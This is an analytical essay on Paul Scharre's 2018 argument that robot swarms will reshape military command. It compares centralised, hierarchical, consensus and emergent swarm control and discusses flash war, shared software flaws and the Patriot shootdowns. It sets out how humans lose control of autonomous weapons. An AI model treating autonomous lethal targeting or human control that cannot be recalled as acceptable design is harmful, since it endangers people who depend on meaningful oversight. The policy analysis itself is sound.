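# Paul Scharre's "How swarming will change warfare" and the control of autonomous swarms

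## What a robot swarm is and how it can be commanded: the work before 2018

In *How swarming will change warfare*, a 2018 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Paul Scharre argues that groups of cooperating robots will change war most deeply by changing command and control, the way a military gives orders, receives reports and coordinates its forces. Scharre served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and then worked at the Pentagon, where, according to his biography at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), he led the group that drafted the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. He is now executive vice president of CNAS, a think tank.

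Scharre had been writing about swarms for four years when the article appeared, and it is hard to judge without some distinctions that he and others had already drawn.

### What counts as a swarm

A swarm is a group of robots that adjust their behaviour to one another in pursuit of a shared goal. *Swarm Robotics*, a study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, cites experts who would call two robots a swarm and others who would require at least forty. Nearly all the experts consulted for the study named size as one characteristic of a swarm, but many added that size alone is not enough. A fleet of remotely piloted aircraft is not a swarm, whatever its size. A group of drones that each fly and attack independently is not a swarm either, because when one is lost, no other moves to fill the gap.

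Drone light shows are hard to classify. At the 2018 Winter Olympics Intel flew 1,218 drones in formation, and an outside computer commanded every one of them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli doubt that this was a swarm. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, has a term that fits such groups, "drones en masse", meaning many drones whose actions people coordinate, live or by advance programming. Yet he also gives the Olympic show as an example of what swarms can do, which suggests how hard the two are to tell apart from the ground, since they differ in software that a spectator cannot see.

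Human attention limits what drones en masse can do, while a swarm handles much of the coordination itself. However, an enemy can attack a swarm by disrupting the messages between its members, a weakness that drones en masse do not have. Someone with a few shop-bought quadcopters can also field drones en masse far more easily than a swarm.

Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, use an even narrower definition. They exclude any group with a central controller or a designated leader, and report that they have seen no true swarm anywhere. Bates runs a company that licenses the kind of software they say is missing, so the strict definition suits the company's interests, though their point about single points of failure does not depend on it. Their definition would rule out two of the four command models that Scharre described in 2015, so the wider definition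 is better for following his argument.

### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the Pentagon's wording. Governments have not agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Discussions of these weapons usually describe a person as in, on or out of "the loop". With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that already had defensive systems with a human-on-the-loop mode, used to protect bases and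 vehicles from attacks that arrive too quickly for a person to respond.

Scharre and Horowitz add that these labels mean little until one names the task. Even machines as simple as a landmine and a toaster run with the human out of the loop. A swarm performs many tasks, and the human's role may differ for each. A hundred drones might choose their own routes and spacing while an officer picks the target and authorises the strike, leaving the swarm to work out which drone is closest and carries the right payload. Such a swarm would be armed without being an autonomous weapon. Kallenborn doubts that this arrangement would work for a truly massive swarm, which he thinks would probably need to do its own targeting as well, but he does not say how large a swarm would have to be.

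### From horse archers to robots

Swarming is much older than robots. In *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000) divided ways of fighting into four types. In a melee, everyone fights alone. Massed troops fight in ranks. In manoeuvre, separate formations move to support one another and outflank the enemy. In swarming, many small, dispersed units strike from all directions, and can scatter and strike again. A melee needs the least information and swarming needs the most, so swarming depends completely on fast communications that an enemy cannot easily break.

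Their swarmers were mostly people. They proposed grouping platoon-sized "pods" into company-sized "clusters" and eliminating many formations above the company. They thought the technology, including drones, already existed and that the obstacle was organisation and habits of mind. So they had linked swarming to a flatter chain of command well over a decade before Scharre did.

*Unleash the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes the four forms as an evolution in which each improves on the one before. The historical cases in the RAND study fit this progression less neatly. Mongol horsemen and the British fighter pilots of 1940 swarmed and won, but the Zulu army of 1879 and the German U-boat packs also swarmed and lost. Communications partly explain these results, but the cases hardly show that swarming generally beats manoeuvre.

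Scharre added a reason to expect the balance to shift toward swarming. Swarming is hard for an army because information must pass quickly between scattered units, and commanders must accept that isolated units may be overwhelmed and leave much of the fighting to whoever is nearest the enemy. People are poorly suited to this, but in Scharre's view cheap robots are ideal.

Scharre's 2014 CNAS report, *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm*, had set out the expected gains from swarms as greater mass, coordination, intelligence and speed. Mass means enough cheap machines to saturate a defence. Coordination means attacks from several sides at once, or a communications network that repairs itself when a member drops out. By intelligence he meant something modest, such as drones pooling their sensor readings and voting on what an object is, so that fooling one of them achieves little.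 Speed comes from reacting on the spot without waiting for instructions.

These were forecasts based on demonstrations, completed or planned, from 2014 and 2015. Small boats carried out a mock escort of a ship on the James River, about a thousand simple robots at Harvard arranged themselves into shapes, and an aerial dogfight of fifty drones against fifty was planned. Scharre himself called military concepts for swarming "largely unexplored".

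### Four ways to command a swarm

One person can direct only a handful of separately tasked machines, a limit that soldiers call the span of control. A large swarm therefore has to be given orders as a group, and the swarm has to turn them into jobs for individual robots. Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) describes four ways to do this, from the most centralised to the least. They can be compared on a small problem in which two drones must visit two targets, one drone to each, and fly the shortest possible total distance.

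| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 km | 3 km |
| Drone B | 3 km | 7 km |

Only two plans cover both targets. Sending A to target 1 and B to target 2 takes 2 + 7 = 9 km. Sending A to target 2 and B to target 1 takes 3 + 3 = 6 km. The second plan is better, even though it sends A to the farther of its two targets.

**Central control.** Every drone reports to one planner, which gives each drone its orders. Because the planner has all four distances, it can compare the totals and find the 6 km plan. Its orders are also the easiest to predict. But central control needs a lot of bandwidth, since a hundred drones and a hundred targets make ten thousand distances, all of which change as things move. Detailed plans can also fail when the battlefield changes faster than the planner can revise them, and an enemy can cripple the whole swarm by destroying the planner or jamming its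 links. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a partial remedy in which one of the drones acts as the planner and, if it is lost, another takes over, such as the one with the lowest tail number. This works only if the successor has the necessary equipment.

In a hierarchical swarm, squad-level controllers each direct a few drones and answer to controllers above them. Less data has to reach the top, a squad can react by itself, and the other leaders keep working if one is lost. If A and B share a squad, their leader finds the 6 km plan just as a central planner would. But if they belong to different squads, and the upper level has given target 1 to A's squad and target 2 to B's, the total is 9 km, and neither squad leader has the information to see that swapping targets would be shorter. Orders also take longer to pass down as the group grows. An expert whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed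 thought the design best for small groups.

In **consensus** coordination, the drones exchange messages and decide by a vote or an auction. Low-bandwidth links between neighbours are enough. In a simple auction, each drone bids its distance to a target and the shortest trip wins. If A bids 2 km for target 1 and B bids 3 km, A wins and B is left with target 2, 7 km away, for a total of 9 km. This happens because the rule awards the shortest single trip first and never revisits the choice. Another round of bargaining would let the drones swap targets, which adds 1 km to A's trip but takes 4 km off B's, for a total of 6 km. That round takes more messages and time, and it needs working links between the drones, which an enemy may be jamming.

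In **emergent coordination**, the drones send no messages. Each reacts to what it can observe, either the movements of its neighbours, as fish do in a school, or traces that others leave in the environment, as termites do when they build (biologists call this stigmergy). There are therefore no messages to jam, and each drone reacts at once. But if the rule is "head for the nearest target", A and B both fly to target 1 and neither visits target 2. A designer could add a second rule, that a drone turns away when another is closer to the same target. B would then divert to target 2 after flying part of the way towards target 1, for a total of 9 km or more. One can work this out on paper for two drones, but it is much harder for hundreds, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that there seems to be no general method for working out how a group will behave from the rules its members follow.

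Sources differ on which model is fastest. Scharre writes that central or hierarchical planning may reach a good plan sooner, while Ekelhof and Persi Paoli associate more decentralised designs with speed. Both can be right, because a central planner may need less time to find a good division of the work, while drones that decide for themselves need less time to respond to the unexpected. In an attack on moving targets, response time may well matter more than flying a few extra kilometres. The Geneva study's rankings are relative judgements that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli drew from literature and interviews, and nobody had compared the designs in the field.

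Scharre is clearly drawn to more decentralised control. His favourite comparison is the scattered parachute drop over Normandy on D-Day, which wrecked the Allied plan but left small groups of soldiers all over the German rear, where the defenders found them nearly impossible to counter. The soldiers needed only crude instructions, such as to run towards gunfire and shoot at anyone in the wrong uniform. The comparison makes robots seem more capable than they are, because a drone has only what its programmers supplied, without the training and common sense a paratrooper brings to a crude order. As late as 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli judged it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order such as "take that hill". The orders that worked, at least in tests, were closer to "go to area B, look for red things and form a boundary around them", and somebody first had to program what a red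 thing and a boundary were.

No single model is best, and Scharre suggested combining them. Emergent coordination could handle the movements of individual drones, central software could move groups, and people could make the larger decisions. A swarm might also use a central planner while its communication links work and switch to local decisions when they fail. People could divide the work, with one monitoring the condition of the machines, another setting goals and a third approving any use of force.

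### The Perdix test

The most advanced public demonstration before the 2018 article took place in October 2016 at China Lake, California. Three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones, each weighing 290 grams with a wingspan of about 30 centimetres. The Department of Defense (2017) credited them with collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", which meant closing up when drones left the group. The swarm had no leader, and every drone communicated with every other. A year earlier the programme had flown a swarm of 20.

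The *Perdix Fact Sheet* from the Strategic Capabilities Office, the Pentagon unit behind the project, compares the operator to a sports coach who calls a play, such as surveying a field, and leaves the drones to decide how to run it. The drones could not change the play. This deliberate limit let operators predict the swarm's behaviour without managing each machine. The official promise that humans would "always be in the loop" held only in a fairly weak sense, since a person chose the play but nobody approved each manoeuvre. The drones were unarmed, so the question of who would approve an attack did not arise.

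The test showed that a hundred small drones could survive ejection at 0.6 times the speed of sound and then coordinate in flight. Both documents come from the organisation that ran the project, and neither mentions jamming or an opponent. These are the conditions that matter most for a design in which every drone communicates with all the others, which for 103 drones means 5,253 pairs.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that Air Force planners in the trials first wanted a flight plan for each drone, but none existed because the drones worked out their paths in the air. The planners had to learn to assign the swarm a box of airspace instead.

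## The 2018 article: swarms and the end of the command pyramid

The officers who planned the Perdix flights had to stop writing a flight plan for each aircraft. In "How swarming will change warfare", published two years later, Scharre predicted that armies would have to give up much more, including a good part of their command structure.

Scharre argues that because cooperating robots react to the battlefield as one, a military can use them to field forces that are larger, faster, better coordinated and more expendable than people alone could provide. Military power then depends less on how many people a country can put in uniform, which helps some countries more than others. But he expects the deepest and most lasting effect to be on command and control.

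The article's argument about numbers was already disputed. A few weeks earlier, Shmuel Shmuel had argued on the defence website War on the Rocks that the computing behind robotic vehicles would also help the defender, because it could make old anti-aircraft guns a cost-effective answer to swarms. Scharre replied with a long Twitter thread on swarms and mass, which the Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018) describes. The outcome of such a contest depends largely on how the cost of shooting down a drone compares with the cost of building one, and each new gun or drone can change that.

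A rich country with few young people and a strong software industry is an obvious candidate to gain from swarms. Poorer countries might gain too. Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, expects the control software to be expensive but the machines to be cheap, so a country that can afford only a few complex weapons could buy many cheap machines instead.

The article's summary lists speed among the advantages of swarms and does not mention escalation. Scharre warns about the speed of machine warfare in *Army of None*, his book of the same year. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) cites the article for the goal of a swarm that adapts to its surroundings in line with a commander's intent. A person would still set the swarm's purpose but leave it to work out the movements.

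### Why command is the crux

Armies are pyramids because one person can direct only a few others. Suppose a force has 1,024 robots that each need individual direction, and a commander can handle four subordinates. The robots need 256 commanders, who need 64 commanders, who need 16, who need 4, who need 1. That makes 341 commanders in five layers, and an order from the top must be passed down five times to reach a robot. A slightly different span of control gives a similar result. The table rounds up where groups do not divide evenly.

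| Subordinates per commander | Commanders for 1,024 robots | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 515 | 7 |
| 4 | 341 | 5 |
| 5 | 258 | 5 |

An army that directs its robots one by one needs about one commander for every three robots, so if it doubles its robots, it needs about twice as many commanders and runs out of people again. Scharre's claim about personnel therefore depends on his claim about command. If a swarm can take orders as a single unit, the same 1,024 robots may need only one operator.

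In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, an interview for the US Army's acquisition magazine, Roght (2017) asked Scharre how many robots one person should control. He answered that it depends on the task and on how much the swarm has to report. One way is to direct each vehicle individually. The operator of a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, tells it where to go, and it flies there and waits for the next task. One person can manage only a single-digit number of such machines, much as the leader of a fire team, the Army's smallest unit, can manage three soldiers but not twenty. The other way is to give a task to a whole swarm of 50, 100 or 1,000 robots without addressing any of them individually. Scharre thought the size of such a swarm was "basically limitless", because to the user it is all one group, like small children chasing a football.

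Engineers have a formula for the limit on directing vehicles, based on a measure that Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, credit to Olsen and Goodrich. Neglect time is how long a robot can manage without attention before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long a person needs to instruct it. The number of robots one person can handle, called the fan-out, is

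fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

If each robot can operate alone for four minutes and takes one minute to instruct, the fan-out, or number of robots one person can control, is (4 + 1) / 1 = 5. To reach 150 with the same one-minute instructions, each robot would have to operate alone for 149 minutes, which would be difficult in a battle. Tasking a swarm avoids this problem because one instruction covers the whole group. The formula then limits how many swarms a person can handle, regardless of how many robots each contains.

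One person has controlled a fairly large swarm, at least on training ranges. Taranta and colleagues developed a control system at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman for OFFSET, a programme on urban swarm tactics run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In OFFSET's final field experiment, in November 2021, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The developers reported this result themselves, and the experiment involved only mock combat. Two years before it, an expert had told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that people were still a long way from working intuitively with swarms of close to 250, the size OFFSET was aiming for.

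A swarm with one operator also needs other people to maintain it. By one count that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite, it can take 168 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air for a day. Small drones need far less care, but people still have to charge, launch, recover and repair 174 vehicles. Swarming is therefore bound to reduce the need for personnel less than it reduces the need for commanders.

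Some evidence also counts against "basically limitless". Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort. When the swarm grew or shrank by two drones between clips, accuracy hardly changed. When it grew by eight, accuracy fell below the level for swarms of unchanged size, and when it shrank by eight, accuracy rose. So size matters to a person who has to keep track of the members. The participants never gave a swarm an order, though, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this monitoring. The earlier research they review is more damaging to Scharre's claim. It found no universal manageable size, and it found that operators often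 still need access to individual robots, for example to diagnose a fault, which returns them to directing vehicles.

### From a tactic to a whole army

In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre extends the claim to the organisation of entire armies. He notes that few sports field more than about a dozen players per team and that military squads usually have seven to fourteen members. He attributes both numbers to the limits of human cognition. A hundred players reacting freely to one another would be chaos, so armies group people into units, usually three to five to a level, and put a leader over each. He thinks AI has no such limit and could coordinate thousands of separately moving elements.

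At first, swarming would be a tactic for particular situations. Later, thousands of units might spread across a battlefield and converge to attack, too many for human defenders to follow. Other militaries might have to copy the method to survive. At that point the command pyramid would be unnecessary and perhaps a hindrance. Scharre considers small tactical swarms a near-term prospect, but he calls the restructuring of whole armies "likely decades away, if at all".

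Armies could probably stop well short of that and still save nearly as many people. Suppose the 1,024 robots form sixteen swarms of 64, each with one operator, and the commanders above them still direct four people each. The force then needs 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 commanders in three layers, which is 320 fewer than before, out of a possible saving of 340. The case for abolishing the upper layers therefore has to rest on speed and coordination across the battlefield, for which there is much less evidence.

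The upper layers also do more than relay orders. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli place a swarm at the tactical level, the lowest of three. At the operational and strategic levels above it, people turn political aims into military objectives and allocate forces. Analysts gather intelligence, specialists nominate targets, and each choice narrows the next person's options. These jobs exist because they require different kinds of knowledge and authority, so a commander with an unlimited span of control would still need people to do them.

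Nor would hierarchy necessarily disappear lower down. A swarm under hierarchical control would still have a chain of command, with software in the middle.

### "Just not today"

Verbruggen's article appeared in the Bulletin a little over two years after Scharre's. Its subtitle says swarms will come "sometime", but "just not today". Journalists had reported swarms over Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan and Armenia had fought for six weeks in autumn 2020. According to Verbruggen, the drone formations of the time were not true swarms because they were pre-programmed or remotely controlled. Tests were not going especially well either. In December 2020 the US military's Golden Horde programme tested swarming software on just two weapons. They chose their behaviour from a programmed playbook and bombed the wrong target.

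Some of the obstacles she lists bear directly on Scharre's argument. He wants robots cheap enough to lose, but small, cheap drones have little of the energy, computing power and sensing that cooperation requires. She also expects commanders to struggle to keep track of so many systems at once. If they have to do so, the span of control will again limit how many robots one person can command.

Much of this is compatible with a forecast, and Verbruggen herself writes that "the swarm is coming". One of her points also supports Scharre. Most automation takes over jobs that people already do, such as driving a platoon's vehicles, but a swarm has no equivalent without autonomy. This is a good reason to expect swarms, if they arrive, to change command more than earlier military robots did. They have been slow to arrive, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) still describes swarming weapons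 as "not yet a fully mature class of technology".

Bates and Quick raise a different problem by imagining a battle between two groups of 500 drones. A single operator runs the Blue group, whose drones fly scripted formations and each attack whatever enemy is nearby. The Red drones share a picture of the battle and divide the targets among themselves, one drone to each, and they can keep doing so when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Only Red is a swarm, yet Blue has already reduced its command structure to one person, so a high ratio of robots to operators does not prove that the robots are swarming. This applies to OFFSET too, since Taranta and colleagues write that "multi-robot system" is the more accurate term for what they built. Part of the pyramid could therefore disappear before true swarms exist, which would make Scharre right about command for a somewhat different reason.

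### Emergence and control

Hälterlein, a media scholar at Paderborn University, argues that even if the technology matures, the self-organisation that makes swarms useful also makes them hard to control. The group's behaviour emerges from many simultaneous interactions, and a small local change can have a disproportionately large effect on the whole. A swarm can therefore go wrong because of how its members affect one another, because an operator intervenes, or because it meets conditions its designers never considered. Neither careful programming nor human supervision removes that risk.

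Commanders then face two opposite dangers, which Hälterlein calls governing too little and governing too much. If they leave the swarm alone, it may do something that defeats the mission or kills the wrong people. If they interfere, they may destroy the adaptability they wanted from it, or even cause the behaviour they were trying to prevent. Scharre had already raised the second danger in his 2015 essay for War on the Rocks, where he wrote that operators would need training to know when to correct a swarm and when a correction would make the outcome worse.

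Scharre and others answer with mission command, a military practice in which a superior states the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it. Armies already accept that they cannot predict every move of a company they send into battle. But a human subordinate can explain a decision or question an order that no longer makes sense. *Stop Saying "AI"*, a paper from 2026, warns that the "reasoning" of a swarm may be fully alien to humans, which would make the swarm hard to supervise during an operation and hard to correct afterwards. According to Hälterlein, Arquilla and Ronfeldt, who had proposed swarming for human troops in 2000, still insisted that someone keep "topsight", an overview of the whole battle.

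Hälterlein's argument applies most clearly to self-organising swarms, the kind he defines. Other designs are more predictable. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli accept that coordination between machines may sometimes leave no human control, but they deny that this is inevitable. They compare designs by resilience, predictability, speed, technical sophistication and operator influence, and no design does well on all of them. A commander trying to overwhelm air defences may accept less predictability in return for resilience and speed, but predictability may matter more against soft targets.

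### What a commander of the group can still decide

A person who commands only the group still makes many decisions, most of them before launch. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, people set the objective, gather the intelligence, choose the targets, and decide whether to use a swarm at all and under what conditions. They also choose the swarm's design, which determines how much they can change later, and they can confine the swarm to an area and a period of time.

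How much an operator can do after launch depends on the swarm's design. Some swarms carry a library of behaviours, and the operator switches between them, for example from search to pursuit. This is relatively predictable, but it works badly when a situation calls for a behaviour that nobody programmed. Other projects aim to let operators give broader orders. In a firefighting example, the operator tells the swarm to secure a perimeter and leaves some of the interpretation to the robots, which have to work out on the spot what the order means.

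CODE, another DARPA programme, gave the person a larger role. Its aircraft proposed actions, and a supervisor could approve them, reject them or ask for more information. CODE's manager told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that it was not a swarm project, although observers often call it one. The manager compared it to a wolf pack, in which each member is capable and knows a common plan.

In all of these designs, the operator's control after launch also depends on communications. If jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer switch behaviours or reject a plan, and the swarm has only the instructions and limits that people set before launch.

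## Army of None and the danger of a war too fast to stop

An operator who has lost contact with a swarm also cannot call off its attack. Scharre's book *Army of None*, published in spring 2018, some months before the Bulletin article, is largely about dangers of this kind. In the first chapter, "The Coming Swarm", Scharre watches researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School fly two teams of ten small drones against each other in a mock dogfight. Under a simple rule called Greedy Shooter, each drone manoeuvred into position to shoot an enemy drone. The red team's commander could tell it to wait, follow, attack or land, but once he had started the attack he could only watch. Red won one round 7–4.

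The Bulletin article describes one person's ability to command a whole swarm as an advantage. In a fight between two swarms, it also means the commander has very little influence over what happens.

### Why armies would hand over control

Scharre's argument starts from the advantage of reacting first. Many countries already have defensive weapons that can fire by themselves, as he told an audience at the Carnegie Council in May 2018. If one army also lets its machines attack without human approval, a rival that still requires approval will react more slowly. The rival may then drop the requirement too, even if it distrusts the machines.

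Some officials have described this pressure openly. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events outpace human reactions, as in cyber warfare. But he conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the country to reconsider. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) cites his remarks as evidence that such restraint may not last.

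When both sides have delegated decisions to machines, each army can test its own software, but not against the enemy's, which is secret. The first real test of how the two behave together therefore comes in a crisis or a battle, and the machines may have exchanged many shots before people understand what is happening. Scharre uses the term "flash war" for fighting that escalates through fast interactions between machines before people can stop it. Heather Roff, a researcher he interviewed, imagined autonomous patrols on both sides of the India-Pakistan border, each permitted to escalate in self-defence and linked to other systems. She worried less about any single machine than about networks of them.

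A related term is "battlefield singularity", or "hyperwar", the point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. Scharre took the first term from Chinese military academics, as he explained in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). The singularity would be a lasting condition of warfare, whereas a flash war could break out between two border patrols long before whole armies fought at that speed. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre still placed the singularity several decades away.

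### The stock market as a warning

No flash war has happened, so Scharre looks to stock trading, where competing programs already act faster than people can. On 6 May 2010 the fund manager Waddell & Reed used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no instructions about price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in microseconds, bought the contracts and quickly resold them. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second period the traders' programs passed 27,000 contracts among themselves.

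The fall in the contracts' price spread to other markets, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices recovered. The algorithm was only one cause of this "flash crash", since traders were already nervous that day and one had been manipulating prices.

Even two very simple programs can run away together. Two booksellers on Amazon had software that reset their prices for the same biology textbook every day. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's, probably because it did not own the book and would have to buy a copy to fill an order. Over one full round, each price was multiplied by

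0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

so both rose by about 27 per cent a day. At that rate a $100 book would reach $23.7 million in 52 days, and the textbook did reach $23.7 million before somebody noticed. If the second seller had added only 0.1 per cent, the product would have been below 1 and the same programs would have slowly lowered the price. Neither seller could have known which would happen without seeing the other's rule, and armies do not show each other theirs.

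In 2012, new software at the trading firm Knight Capital malfunctioned without any action by an opponent. It did not register that it had completed its trades, so it kept repeating them, and the developers had not installed a switch to turn it off. Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, more than the $365 million it had in assets.

Regulators now limit the damage from such failures with "circuit breakers". If a share price stays outside a band around its recent average for more than fifteen seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,200 circuit breakers tripped. Small flash crashes are still common, but they rarely grow into large ones.

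War has no equivalent of a trading halt. An exchange can stop trading because every trader is subject to its rules, but two states at war have no authority above them, as Altmann and Sauer point out. The exchanges also cancelled tens of thousands of trades after the 2010 crash, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone.

In another respect, the analogy exaggerates the danger. Bradford Tousley, a DARPA director, told Scharre that he was not worried about a flash war, because weapons have to travel. Even a hypersonic missile might take 20 minutes to cover 700 miles, which gives people time to think. He made exceptions for cyberspace and electronic warfare, where a disaster can happen in milliseconds.

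Tousley's objection is a good one for forces that are far apart, but opposing swarms may be close together. Two swarms 500 metres apart, each flying towards the other at 30 metres a second, would meet in about eight seconds. A flash war therefore seems most plausible between forces that are already near each other. It would probably spread to a whole region more slowly, leaving people some chance to intervene, unless they had linked distant weapons to the same automatic response.

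### One flaw in 5,000 drones

An autonomous weapon can also do great damage without an enemy machine to trigger it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) judges a weapon by its "damage potential", the harm it could do once it starts to fail until a person can correct it. That harm depends on the weapon's warhead, speed of attack, range and amount of ammunition, and on how long a person takes to step in.

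Scharre compares what different weapons could do if they all used the same radar-seeking sensor and it mistook a friendly radar for an enemy one. A HARM missile, launched at a particular target, flies for about four and a half minutes and could destroy at most one wrong target, close to where it was aimed. An Israeli Harpy could also destroy only one, but it searches a wide area for over two and a half hours. A reusable drone that carried several missiles and fired without human approval could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out. If a person had to approve each shot, the same drone might make one mistake before its operator stopped it.

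The danger grows when many weapons share the same software. Suppose an army launches 5,000 drones and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target. If the drones fail independently, about five will do so. If instead they all have the same hidden flaw, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that they meet the conditions that trigger it, the average is still five, but either none of the drones attacks the wrong target or all 5,000 do.

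| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per launch | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that no drone fails | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| Chance that all 5,000 fail | practically zero | 0.1% |

If the drones failed independently, the army would see a few errors on almost every launch and could plan for them. Because they share a flaw, it would probably see a hundred perfect launches and conclude that the drones were safe. But with a 0.1 per cent risk on each launch, the chance of at least one total failure in a thousand launches is about 63 per cent. Scharre draws here on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents in complex, tightly connected systems are rare but inevitable given enough time.

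Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, but drones with identical software might. The voting among drones that Scharre described in 2014 works well against independent errors but can't correct a shared flaw, because all the drones would vote for the same wrong answer.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radar missile. The electronic system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not work properly. The operator, who had to approve the shot, accepted the computer's mistake, and the Tornado's crew died.

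Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that people could double-check a target before firing. On 2 April a Patriot showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready was in effect an order to fire. With no ballistic missile to hit, the Patriot's missile struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

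Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, was not surprised. He had warned about its automatic mode in 1992, and the Army had since reduced the training and experience of its crews. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom" followed by a minute of panic. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such a machine, and writes that with a poorly trained crew it is in effect fully automatic. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make swarms safe by putting a human on the loop, or even in the loop, as the operator who approved the attack on the Tornado was.

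The two shootdowns were among only 11 Patriot engagements in the war, but coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the system hit roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, and they fired no more in that campaign. The nine days between the two accidents were not enough time to prevent the second, and a large swarm with a shared flaw could make all its mistakes in a single afternoon.

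### Starting, limiting and ending a war

Whether such an accident leads to war depends on the crisis around it. Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis has a reason to strike first. Escalation control is leaders' ability to keep fighting from growing beyond what they intend, and war termination is their ability to end it. Swarms could affect each differently.

Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to damage crisis stability. They imagine two swarms close together during a severe political crisis. Software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack, and any delay may mean the swarm is destroyed. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, or a sudden turn by an enemy drone, could set off a counterattack. They also think leaders would be tempted to attack deliberately, because swarms are cheap, put no soldiers at risk and are hard to defend against.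 Small drones might even damage the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on, a possibility that could make a state more nervous even if it doubted such a strike would succeed.

Scharre is less sure that swarms favour the attacker. Defenders can use them too, though predictions that swarms will overwhelm defences often assume that only attackers have them. He also points out that autonomy could make a crisis safer. If an army's weapons can fight without a radio link, an enemy has less reason to destroy its satellites in a surprise attack. But he considers speed clearly harmful, since it leaves leaders less time to find out whether an alarm is false.

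Speed also makes escalation harder to control, even when every machine works as intended. People are poor at predicting what they will want in situations they have never faced. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers agreed in advance that if the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, the United States would attack. When a missile brought one down, they changed their minds because the shootdown might have been an accident. A swarm programmed with their first decision would have attacked as instructed, and the advisers would have lost control of the crisis.

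To end a war, leaders must be able to recall their weapons. Scharre compares an autonomous weapon without a radio link to the armies at the Battle of New Orleans, who fought because they had not heard that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. The ability to fight through jamming makes a surprise attack less tempting, but it is a liability when a war should end. However, a drone in flight cannot fight on for weeks, since even a Harpy has to come down after a few hours. The worst case is probably an attack after a ceasefire that persuades the other side to resume fighting.

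### When states might hold back

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who wrote with Scharre on autonomy in 2015, begins by asking when a state would use autonomous weapons at all. His 2019 article "When Speed Kills" concerns arms races and deterrence. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which describes a talk on the subject, he concentrates on the weapons' greater speed and the reduced human control over them. Even a military that wants the speed has good reason to fear having less control.

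The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed may bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat. A cautious leader might therefore hold back, but one who expected the enemy to attack might do the opposite. Horowitz also argued that leaders are more likely to automate their nuclear forces the less confident they are that those forces would survive an attack.

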